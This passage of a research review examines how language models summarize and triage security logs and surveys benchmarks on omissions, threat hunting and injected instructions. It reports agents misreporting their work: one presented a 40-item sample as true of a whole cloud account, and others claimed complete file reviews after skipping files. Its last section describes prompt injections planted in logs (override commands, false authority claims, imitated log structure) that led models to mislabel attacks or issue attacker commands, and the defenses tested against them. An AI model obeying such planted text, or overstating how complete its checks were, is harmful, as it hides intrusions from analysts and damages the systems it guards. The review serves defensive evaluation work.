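
Ma and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate these systems. ROUGE-like scores only partly reflect how useful a summary is during an incident, and results depend heavily on which part of the log the model received. A summary can also read well when the logs barely support it. Some work on diagnosing the causes of failures has been tested in industry, but summarization is still evaluated largely on benchmarks. They recommend linking statements to evidence and testing faithfulness more rigorously. Both would help an analyst spot an invented event, but linking would not reveal an omitted one, because the summary contains no statement about it.

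The review cites no study that measures how often log summaries leave out important events, let alone rare decisive events in high-volume logs, so a security team that measures its own omission rate has no figure from the review to compare it with. Indirect evidence comes from tests of detectors that read summaries, of models that look for missing text, and of summaries in medicine.

### Summaries of summaries

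When a log is too long for one prompt, a system can summarize parts of it and then summarize the results. Each level of summary can lose the decisive event. If each level keeps the event 95% of the time, independently of the others, three levels keep it 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of the time and omit it 14% of the time. At 90% per level, they omit it 27% of the time. In practice, omissions at different levels probably aren't independent, since an event that looks minor in one summary may look minor in the next.

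KRONE uses this kind of hierarchy to detect anomalies. Ma, Liu and colleagues tested it partly on logs from ByteDance's cloud service (*KRONE*, 2026). The system first reduces each log line to its template. A language model then extracts an entity, an action and a status from each template. In "Open session started", for example, the entity is the session, the action is opening it and the status is "started". KRONE uses these labels to split a long sequence of log lines into short pieces.

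A login might produce six log lines, two each from the parts of the program that open the session, check the password and exchange data. KRONE summarizes the lines for each action, combines those summaries into one for each part of the program, and then combines these into a summary of the whole login. Programs repeat the same actions, so the system can store the summary of a piece of the log and reuse it whenever that piece reappears.

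KRONE finds anomalies by comparing each piece of a log sequence with pieces from normal operation. A piece that matches one exactly passes. For some kinds of piece, if there is no match, a model uses the piece's summary and summaries of the five most similar normal pieces to classify it as normal or abnormal. If any piece is abnormal, the whole sequence counts as an anomaly.

The levels matter because an attack or fault can consist of normal parts in an abnormal order. If the program opens a session and exchanges data without checking the password, every line in the log is ordinary, and the only sign of trouble is that two lines are missing. KRONE can catch this at the top level, where it stores the usual order of the three parts. On ByteDance's logs, 97% of the true anomalies it detected showed up at the top level. Its F1 score on those logs was 15.1% with only the lowest level switched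 on and 92.8% with all three. On logs from two supercomputers, nearly all the anomalies were visible at the lowest level.

KRONE found between 99.3% and 100% of the true anomalies (its recall) on four datasets, although on one of them about 40% of its alarms were false. All the language-model methods in the comparison used ChatGPT-3.5, so a current model might do better.

KRONE missed more anomalies when a language model judged from summaries. With exact matching alone, it missed 0.01% of the anomalies in the file-system logs. After the researchers added the model to dismiss false alarms, it missed 0.69%. The dataset has roughly 16,600 anomalous sequences, so the number missed rose from about 2 to more than 100, while the share of alarms that were real rose from 76.7% to 80.7%. On ByteDance's logs, missed anomalies rose from none to 0.67%. These losses are small, and the experiment doesn't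 show whether they came from summaries that left out the telltale detail or from a model that read it and misjudged it.

The other comparison replaced KRONE's hierarchy with one from RAPTOR, a method that groups ordinary text by similarity and summarizes the groups. With this hierarchy, the same detector missed 27.1% of the anomalies in the file-system logs, but only 1.5% in one supercomputer's logs and none in the other's. A grouping method that works on one kind of log can therefore do badly on another, so a team would have to test it on its own logs.

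KRONE's published examples also include an explanation that is probably unfaithful to its evidence. The detector correctly flagged the decisive record, which was about a block of data that belonged to no file, but the model's explanation described an interrupted read or write.

These results come from labeled system logs, and most of the anomalies are faults rather than break-ins. KRONE would be poorly suited to detecting the stolen-password login described earlier, because it builds its summaries from templates, which leave out the user's name and address. Ma, Liu and colleagues consider merging a normal and an abnormal event into one template the only fatal kind of parsing error, and report that the parser they used was at least 95.5% accurate on the public datasets.

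*LogCopilot* (2026) describes another layered system, which answers questions about logs in ordinary language. It summarizes the changing values in log messages, then the templates that contain them, then the workflows that the templates form. To limit the text, it groups similar workflows, picks the most representative ones, and takes one real sequence at random for each. This is a sensible way to explain what a system normally does, but for finding an intrusion it has the same weakness as other random samples. An intruder's unusual workflow also might not be picked as representative.

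### Noticing what is missing

A team could ask a second model to compare the summary with the log and report what is missing, but this is harder than it sounds. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were gone. The documents were poems, lists of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. Across 4,302 tasks, the two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, far less than current models can process.

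Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that was still there. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40.0%. A simple program that compares the two versions would solve every task.

The same models were much better at noticing additions. When the experimenters inserted foreign lines instead of removing original ones, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 35.7%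 to 64.9%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

Removing fewer lines made the task harder, especially with poems and numbers. That is discouraging for log triage, where the concern is a single missing event. The models also had an advantage that a reviewer of log summaries lacks, since the two versions they compared were identical apart from the deletions. A log summary rewords everything and is supposed to leave out most of the log, so the reviewer must find the one important omission among thousands.

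Models have since improved on part of this benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a study of how to make machine-learning evaluations reproducible, reran it with two automatically generated versions of the test program. In results listed under Claude 4 Sonnet, both versions gave scores of about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but on code changes one gave 23.4% and the other 44.7%. The test program therefore affects the score a great deal, though the code results were poor with both versions. Code changes are arguably the most like logs of the three materials, because their lines are short, rigid and often similar. However, neither study used logs, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of those tested.

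The effect of input length on performance depends on the task. Developers often advertise long-input ability with the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one out-of-place sentence in a long text. Fu and colleagues describe that test as essentially solved, and say that length makes a difference only above about 100,000 tokens. In their own tests, which ask models to find what is missing, length mattered below 5,000 tokens. It accounted for 55% of the variation in scores for poems, averaged over three models, compared with 19% for numbers and 8% for code changes. One small model, Mixtral 8x7B, found every needle at a similar length but averaged 14.7% on the missing-content tests.

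A perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test is weak evidence that a model will keep a decisive event in a summary. In these tests, the needle stands out from the surrounding text, and the tester asks the model to find it. An intruder's login looks like the thousands of logins around it, and someone who asks for a summary of the day's logs doesn't mention it. The next section covers tests in which a model actively searches for an attack, which is a different task from summarizing.

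### Omissions in medical notes

The most direct measurements of omission come from medicine, where language models draft notes from recorded consultations and summarize patients' records. These tests use prose and short conversations, so their rates may not apply to logs. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which human reviewers checked AI-written notes, and omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. These figures are shares of errors, so they don't give the chance that a given fact is omitted.

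The usual automatic check is a "judge", a second model that reads the conversation and the note and reports problems. To test whether judges detect omissions, Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at an AI evaluation company, built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers then measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight judge designs, judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with missing facts.

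Making the pairs was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone planning a similar test on log summaries would have to check that an event is really absent, since a summary might include the intruder's login only indirectly, as "unusual administrator activity".

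Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts that the conversation established, then check the note for each one separately. Rewording the judge's instructions hadn't helped, nor had taking a vote among several answers. With the list, the model answers questions such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?" One version of this check ran the listing and checking as separate steps, and flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. Another did everything in a single prompt, at about a tenth of the cost, and flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones.

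If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the version with separate steps would catch about 25 of them and raise about 24 false alarms, while the single prompt would catch 37 and raise 56 false alarms. Both do better than chance, but they miss most omissions, so a clean result is weak evidence that a note is complete. Both versions also failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

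*One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial note-taking systems, found that the settings that worked on the benchmark didn't work on real products. Each checker's alarm threshold had to be reset using correct notes from the system being checked. With a new threshold, the single prompt still detected more than an ordinary judge, with half the false alarms. A security team that borrowed such a checker would presumably have to reset the threshold too, and logs differ from medical notes far more than one product's notes differ from another's.

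*COVERAGE-TRACE* tests for omission without a judge. An evaluator replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and leaves the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is, given the altered source. In a log, the evaluator might change the outside address in the stolen-password login to an internal one. A summary that mentions a login from outside should then become less probable, while the probability of a summary that omits the login should barely change. Karkehabadi and colleagues average over several replacements, because any single one might be a poor choice. The method could help a team test summaries of past attacks, but it can't find an unknown omission in today's logs, because the evaluator must already know which fact to change.

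Listing the facts first and then checking the summary for them has the same problem with large logs. Consultations in Fox and colleagues' benchmark had an average of between 25 and 33 core facts, few enough to check one by one. A day of logs may have a million events, so the model that makes the list has to select the important ones, which the summarizer may have failed to do. If the list omits the intruder's login, the checker won't look for it in the summary.

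Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. OmitEHR then flags any high-ranking sentence that is missing from the AI summary. It predicted which sentences mattered better than every other method they tried, including asking a language model to judge. A full check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. A security team with years of incident reports written by analysts could try the same approach. It would probably work best for the kinds of event that analysts have often written up, and less well for an intrusion unlike any they have seen.

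## How well AI analysts find rare attacks in large logs

The tests in this section require a model to search logs, query a database or label records, rather than summarize a batch it is given, and the testers count what it finds. As before, nobody planted text to influence the model. The results depend heavily on how much the testers tell the model. Leading models do very well on specific questions about a known incident. In an open hunt, where the model gets a database of logs and has to work out which records are malicious, the best published score is below 5%.

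### Questions about a known incident

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on the logs of a fictional company's cloud account. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the SIEM that collected the logs. They simulated eight attacks, each modeled on a real one, and stored the records in 57 database tables. A program linked every alert to the accounts, machines and files it mentioned, and a language model turned those links into questions. Each question gives the agent one alert and a few related details, and the agent must find a detail connected to a different alert, such as an account's internal ID. The agent has to discover how the tables are laid out and can take up to 25 steps.

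Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 19 models, averaged 0.606 on 589 test questions, and GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Newer models have since replaced both. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it includes the last intermediate finding, 0.16 if it includes only the one before that, and so on, so a score of 0.606 doesn't mean that 60.6% of the answers were correct. Every question concerns an attack that took place, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

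Newer models do better on a similar test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, taken from a public competition run by Splunk, another SIEM vendor. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%. The strongest models nearly reached their best results within about 20 tool calls.

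These scores probably overstate the models' ability. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent received findings from earlier questions, and after each wrong answer it got a hint but lost points. The data and answers have also been public since 2017. In control runs without tools, some models answered a substantial share of the questions, presumably from memory.

In *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a test from Meta and the security software company CrowdStrike, the model reads a report and answers multiple-choice questions about it, with no searching involved. Questions can have several correct options. Some reports describe what a malicious program did in CrowdStrike's sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious software. Others are published accounts of attackers and their methods. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), prompts for the malware questions can reach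 128,000 tokens, and an answer counts as an exact match only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one.

By that measure, 2025 models scored percentages from the teens to the high 20s on the malware questions and about 43% to 53% on the questions about attackers, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMs in the SOC*. Random guessing would score 0.63% and 1.7%. Every malware sample is malicious, so the test measures interpretation rather than detection and gives no false alarm rate. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark based on a 51-day stream of company records, objects that the model never has to extract evidence from raw telemetry.

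The newest models can find the right part of a database fairly easily. In one task in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), an agent had to find which of 12 telemetry tables held the evidence of an attack. The queries Claude Opus 5 submitted covered 92% of the relevant tables and almost never touched an irrelevant one. Finding the right rows within those tables is harder, since a single table can hold millions.

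### Investigations that start from an alert

In daily work, the agent usually starts with an alert, which may be false, rather than a well-formed question. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and security services. They replayed incidents from the company's own response records in test accounts, producing 475 alerts about attacks and 319 about harmless activity. The agent confirmed 97.1% of the attacks and wrongly escalated 85 of the harmless alerts, or 27%.

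Begimher and colleagues also listed the facts in each case that an investigator could learn only by looking beyond the alert, such as which files an intruder opened with a stolen password. In the attack cases, the agent reported 41.9% of these facts. A program matched reported facts to the list by comparing sequences of words, so it may have missed some that the agent phrased differently. The program agreed with human reviewers on 91.3% of findings, so wording probably doesn't explain most of the missing facts. The agent was much better at judging an event that someone had already pointed out than at finding the events around it.

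Attacks made up 60% of the alerts in this test. At the supercomputing center described earlier, about 2 of the 24,000 alerts on the quietest days concerned a successful attack. If the agent wrongly escalated 27% of the rest, analysts there would receive about 6,400 harmless alerts a day.

The detection rate of Amazon's agent may not carry over to other settings either. The best of the first five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of attack alerts, compared with 2.9% for Amazon's agent, though the two tests used different models and attacks.

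*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find traces of an intrusion when those traces had triggered no alert. The researchers, from the cloud provider Alibaba and a university in Hong Kong, broke into ten servers and gave agents copies of the disks, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Agents reliably found the problems that had triggered alerts but often missed those that had not. On average, the 23 models met 75.4% of the detection criteria for direct traces of the intrusion but only 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to get back in later.

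The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on detection and repair plans combined, and no model found and fixed everything on any server. All ten servers had been compromised, so an agent that assumed every server was compromised would have been correct each time.

### Open hunts

Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave the AI agent no starting alert. They built databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records by combining recordings of attack techniques, shifting the times and disguising the names. The agent queried the database and submitted the exact times of the events it considered malicious. The researchers determined which events were malicious using Sigma rules, which are detection rules written in a widely shared format. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found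 them all.

To pass Simbian's test, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none. Simbian sells AI agents for SOC work, penetration testing and threat hunting, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a model on its own isn't enough.

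News coverage gave a much higher figure for the same model. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reported an average success rate of 46%. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, which covers a version with 11 models, reported a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of malicious events found. The higher figure appears to be an average over tactics, which can differ widely from the share of all malicious events found. Suppose a database holds 10 events from password theft and 990 from scanning, and a model finds 9 of the 10 and 20 of the 990. It has found 90% of the first group and 2% of the second, so its average per tactic is 46%, but it has found only 29 of the 1,000 events, or 2.9%.

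A model that finds only 3.8% of the malicious events can therefore still recognize a larger share of the attacks, because an analyst can take over from there if those events include the decisive one. The share of events found doesn't measure how many of the simulated attacks the model recognized, which someone judging a triage system would want to know. It also doesn't measure how many harmless records the model flagged.

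Even in this hunt, every database contained an attack, and the instructions told the agent to look for one. According to Black Hat MEA, the agent also received a threat briefing. It never had to decide whether a log that looked quiet contained an attack at all, as analysts in a SOC usually must.

No one appears to have published scores on this benchmark for the strongest models of late 2026. These models would probably do better than Claude Opus 4.6, but how much better is unknown. Newer tests don't necessarily fill the gap. *LEGION* (2026), a November benchmark on investigations with sparse evidence, still tells the agent in its instructions that it has received an alert to investigate.

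CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that public benchmarks don't test whether AI can detect real attackers in real telemetry. This argument serves CrowdStrike's interests, since the company sells products built on its customers' telemetry. But the point is fair, because public tests of open-ended threat hunting rely on staged attacks, and a real intruder may behave differently from someone following a script.

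### Why a specific question is easier

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent, "Which outside address logged in as backup-admin on December 5?" From the question, the agent learns that something happened, which account it involved and when. A single search cuts thousands of logins to a handful, and the agent knows it has finished when it has an address. If the analyst instead asks whether anything in 100,000 records looks malicious, the agent has to choose what to search for, judge each result against what is normal for the company, and decide when to stop, with no sign if it has stopped too early.

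The published scores fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 on Microsoft's questions, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events in Simbian's hunt. In an earlier Simbian test, models completed 61% to 67% of the tasks in an alert investigation when Simbian's product had split the work into defined steps, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. But these tests differ in their data, models and units, so the size of the gap between their scores means little.

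Experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, so that GPT-4o had to answer the same questions from raw logs, its score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, it scored 0.459, partly because the researchers had built the questions from those tables. Extending the logs from a single incident to 44 days lowered the score only from 0.260 to 0.248. Wu and colleagues suggest the drop was small because many questions mention a time, so the agent knows where to look however long the log is. An agent in an open-ended hunt doesn't have that information.

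Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DiagChain*, varied the amount of irrelevant material. They asked agents to reconstruct attacks step by step from three versions of the same logs. The clean version kept only the core evidence, the noisy version added harmless or distracting activity, and the raw version covered a broader stretch of the original log. For GPT-5.5, the share of attack steps for which the agent retrieved at least one relevant record was:

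| Length of attack | Clean logs | Noisy logs | Raw logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 steps | 100% | 92% | 83% |
| 6 to 15 steps | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| 16 or more steps | 94% | 85% | 72% |

The decline from left to right is a more useful comparison than the difference between short and long attacks, which come mostly from different sources. In the raw logs of the longest attacks, GPT-5.5 found no evidence for 28% of the steps, even though its task was to reconstruct an attack.

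Models also made mistakes after retrieving the evidence. Across all 69 cases, the best configuration got only 39.6% of the 849 steps right at every stage. Larger models mostly had trouble putting the evidence in order. Smaller ones often retrieved a relevant record but left it out of their reconstruction.

### Stopping too soon

An agent in an open hunt must decide when to stop searching. In Simbian's test, each agent could make 50 queries, but Black Hat MEA reports that some stopped early because they concluded they had finished. Similarly, Tsegai and colleagues saw agents treat an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened.

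Recent models can still miss important security findings. Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra access to a company's live cloud account and asked 28 questions about its security. The questions concerned the account's inventory and settings, such as which storage areas were open to the public, not its logs. The researchers work for Sola Security, which sells a security platform, and they compared the agents with their own product. Of the valid findings pooled from all three systems and weighted by importance, Sola's product found 54.9%, the agent using Claude Opus 4.8 found 34.0%, and the one using GPT-6 Astra found 28.1%.

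How the agents worded their answers matters more here than the ranking. In one case, the Claude agent checked 40 of roughly 5,000 storage areas and reported that no access policies existed, but 65 of the 5,000 had a policy that let anyone read them. A random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time, so finding none was unsurprising. The agent's error was to present the result as true of the whole account. It disclosed the sample size only in data attached to the answer, though an analyst would be more likely to see it in the answer itself.

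Goldberg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which leading agents reviewed a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it had skipped some. A log agent that did the same would report "no sign of intrusion" after searching a small part of the day's records.

### Attacks that models read but don't recognize

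An AI agent can miss an attack because it never retrieves the decisive record, or because it retrieves the record and mistakes it for routine activity. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, removed the first possibility by giving the models every record. They used short extracts from computers' logs of programs, files and network connections. Preprocessing reduced one three-minute Windows recording from 1.78 million lines to 3,189. The models read the condensed logs in chunks of 400 lines.

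One task was to find lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one machine to gain control of another. Data from a recorded exercise contained 19 such movements in 61,121 lines, or about one per 3,200 lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most, 7, and raised 30 false alarms. GPT-5 found 1 and raised 3 false alarms. A report counted as correct only if it gave the right time and target machine, so a model may have detected other movements but got one of these details wrong. Still, the instructions described exactly what to look for, and the prompt included every relevant line.

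Thirty false alarms in 61,121 lines is a rate of only 0.05%, but at that rate a company that logs a million lines a day would get about 490 false alarms daily.

The models were better at detecting whether an extract contained any attack. All five models detected all five attacks in the same data, but they also flagged between 8% (GPT-5) and 80% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the harmless chunks. An attack counted as found if the model flagged any chunk of it, so a model that flagged everything would also have found all five. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may flag fewer harmless chunks.

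A model can also recognize an attack without understanding how far it got. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models small sets of records that all belonged to attacks. The models had to decide whether each set showed preparation, execution, a result, or too little to tell. For example, a web server's log might show a request for its password file and a success code without proving that the file left the server. To establish that it did, the model has to connect the request with records of the command running and of the network reply. The best model was right on 44.4% of 216 sets, where guessing would score 25%. A model that can't tell an attempted break-in from a successful one has little basis for deciding which to put at the top of a report.

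### From searching to summarizing

None of these tests asked for a summary of a day's logs, so any conclusion about summaries is an inference. If a model doesn't recognize an event as part of an attack when it is looking for attacks, it is unlikely to highlight that event in a summary that must also cover everything else. It may still mention the event, for instance as one of several administrator logins, but an analyst skimming the summary would have no reason to look closer.

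Some of these results are stronger evidence about summarizing than others. Simbian's 3.8% partly reflects records that the agents never retrieved, which wouldn't be a problem for a summarizer that receives those records in its prompt. The lateral movement test is closer to summarizing, because the models read every line and still missed most of the attacks. Liu and colleagues' finding about smaller models is closer still, because those models retrieved the evidence and then left it out of what they wrote.

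A good search score is weaker evidence about a model's summaries than a bad one is, because the questions in the Splunk competition, like those in needle-in-a-haystack tests, specified what to look for.

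## Experiments with instructions planted in logs

Every omission and missed attack in the last two sections was accidental. This section covers experiments in which researchers planted text in the logs and measured whether it changed the model's labels, summaries or actions. Attack success rates vary widely, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count an ordinary mistake by the model as a successful attack, while others would not count a summary that omits an intrusion.

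### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on all three jobs that models do in a SOC: labeling log records, summarizing them and recommending responses. For each condition, they generated 200 records from templates, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious records covered familiar attacks, such as database injection, logins with stolen passwords and scanning. The researchers planted text in a randomly chosen field of each malicious record, using only fields that an outsider could fill in, and left the harmless records unchanged.

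They used four kinds of planted text: plain commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and commands made to look like encoded data. They tried each kind against four setups:

- no defense
- markers around each field, with a warning that the contents are untrusted data
- the markers and warning, plus a filter that replaces suspicious phrases
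- the markers and warning, plus structured output, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations

With three jobs, this made 48 conditions. The table compares the attack success rate with no defense and with structured output, which had the lowest average rate of any setup.

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commands | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
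| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Commands made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Plain commands are the best-known form of prompt injection, and they never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers train models to resist them. A team that tests its system only with such commands could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. False claims of authority led the undefended model to label 82 of the 120 malicious records benign. The margin of error on the main rates is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so only the large differences in the table are meaningful.

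The success rate, averaged over the three jobs and four kinds of text, was 26.6% with no defense, 17.3% with markers and a warning, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with structured output. These averages include the encoded-looking commands, which never worked. Without them, the rate was 35.4% with no defense and 15.8% with structured output. For false authority and imitated structure alone, it was 50.5% with no defense and 23.5% with structured output. This last pair is the most relevant to a defender, because an attacker has no reason to use text that fails.

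Adding another defense sometimes made attacks more successful. Markers and a warning cut the success rate of false authority on labels from 68% to 15%, but the rate was 22% when the researchers also added the filter and 33% when they added structured output instead of the filter. The difference between 15% and 22% could be due to chance, but the rise to 33% is too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that structured output comes too late, after the model has read the false claim, and that a choice between two answers makes the model favor "benign". The reason for the rise is unclear, though, because their own description allows three labels, including "suspicious", and the task already asked for a label.

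Attacks that imitated structure succeeded against summaries 27% of the time with the filter and 38% with structured output, so structured output wasn't the best defense here either. The researchers did not test the two defenses together. Their tables give rates only for malicious records, so they don't show how many harmless records each setup mislabeled.

### What counts as a spoiled summary

The 96% success rate for summaries includes more than omissions. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as spoiled if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a benign verdict that the record contradicted. They also describe summaries that mention the attack in softer terms. An analyst could still follow up on those, unlike summaries that omit the attack.

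In a separate count, none of these summaries had an explicit benign label. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that a monitor looking for such labels would miss nearly every successful attack on a summary. But the one spoiled summary they print calls its record benign, despite an obvious database attack. The count therefore seems to have missed at least one label, and it's impossible to tell from the figures how the 96% divides between omissions, softened descriptions and false verdicts.

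The model also read each record on its own. A summary of one malicious record has little to describe except the attack, so this test is weak evidence of how a model would report on a day's logs. With more records in the prompt, the planted text might have less influence, as it mostly did in the tests by Emerging Evaluations Project. But the model would also have to leave out most of the records, so even a small influence might be enough to make it omit the decisive one.

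None of the 48 conditions used malicious records without planted text, which would have shown how often the model failed by itself. The records with encoded-looking commands are a rough substitute, because the commands had no measurable effect and the model probably treated these records much as it would have without them. It missed none of the attacks in these 120 records, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. This model therefore rarely made accidental mistakes on obvious attacks presented one at a time, and planted text caused most of the failures in the table.

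Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that simulated a model's answers, using rates based on earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would get an undefended model to label 92% of malicious records benign, but the actual figure was 0%. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 would be perfect. Rates measured on older models were a poor guide to gpt-4o-mini, and its rates may be an equally poor guide to the models that SOCs use now.

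### A larger benchmark with layered defenses

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. They tested three production models with attacks meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Under baseline conditions, the attacks' success rate averaged 83.4% across the models and reached 88.2%.

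Of the four goals, only concealment corresponds to losing a decisive event. If the goals had equal weight, the concealment rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 100% and the average would still be 83.4%. Comparing that average with the 26.6% from Pandey and Bhujang is also misleading, because their figure includes many attacks that never worked. Their highest rate, 96%, is above all of the LogInject averages.

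Karanjai and colleagues then combined an input filter, stricter instructions to the model and a check on the output. This combination reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. At that rate, attacks would succeed in about 216 of the 2,569 entries with planted text. They also found that filters that judge one entry at a time are not enough, because planted text can be spread over several entries.

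A fifth of the entries in LogInject contain planted text, far more than in any ordinary log, so a filter's false alarms look less serious in the benchmark than they would in practice. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless entries would flag about 100 of them in the benchmark, compared with 2,569 real cases. In a company that logs a million events a day, it would flag about 10,000 harmless records a day. If it deleted them, it could lose more evidence by accident than attackers could hide. A team considering these defenses would need to measure that loss on its own logs.

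### Agents that can run commands

Some agents read logs to repair a system and can change its settings. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether text in cloud logs could make such an agent run an attacker's command. The benchmark has 42 items, including error logs, build output and incident reports. Of these, 32 contain a planted command and 10 describe harmless faults. Shah tested each of eight models five times on every item, giving 160 trials per model with planted commands and 50 without. The test program intercepted all commands, so none ran.

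These are the results when the instructions told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems:

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
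| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may still be vulnerable, even though no attack on it succeeded in 160 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate would extend to 2.3%. But they weren't fully independent, because each item appeared five times. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one obvious item all five times and obeyed a better-disguised one all five times. If repeats always gave the same result, there would be only 32 independent trials, and the interval would extend to about 11%.

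Counting only exact matches also misses other risky commands that the planted text may have prompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials it issued another command that the test program classified as dangerous. It never did this on the harmless items, so the planted text may have pushed it toward riskier actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognized a planted command as suspicious, removed the most obviously harmful part and issued the rest, which would still have changed a production setting.

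The broader measure has the opposite problem, because it includes dangerous commands that an agent would issue even without an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text and 18% of trials without any. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 44% of the harmless items. Without the harmless items for comparison, all of these commands would have looked like results of the attack. Shah had not validated the fixed text patterns used to classify commands, so some commands labeled dangerous may have been reasonable repairs.

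A model that often noticed the attack could still follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 128 of 160 trials, more than any other model, but issued the exact planted command in 14. Kimi K2.5 flagged the text in 34 trials and issued the command in 19.

Exact matches fell sharply when Shah added an instruction telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes. The rate dropped to 30.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 1% for the other six. This is encouraging for triage systems, which usually only report. But the test counted commands and did not check what the reports contained, so an agent that repeated the planted command as advice to an analyst would have scored as safe.

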